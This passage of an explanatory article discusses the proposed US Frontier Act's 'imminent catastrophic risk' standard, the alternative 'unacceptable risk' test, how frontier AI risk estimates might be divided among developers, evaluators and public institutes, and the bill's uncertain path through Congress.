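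The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development for an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The word "imminent" could exclude serious risks. A 1% yearly chance of a $20 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $200 billion a year, yet few people would call the disaster imminent. The test would not clearly cover a model with poorly guarded weights that a state might steal next year, either. Amodei's "unacceptable risk" would cover both cases but gives officials much more discretion, so it needs published limits and a right of appeal more than the narrower test does.

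It would be sensible for developers to estimate the risk, outside evaluators to check the estimate, and a public body to set the limit. Developers know the most about their models, but they profit from releasing them. Public institutes may know things about attackers that companies don't, and Caputo and colleagues recommend that the institutes supply this information for companies' risk estimates.

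Congress hasn't adopted any of these plans. In September, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the Frontier Act with Democrat Lori Trahan, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might get a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The broader draft behind the bill would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, while Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.
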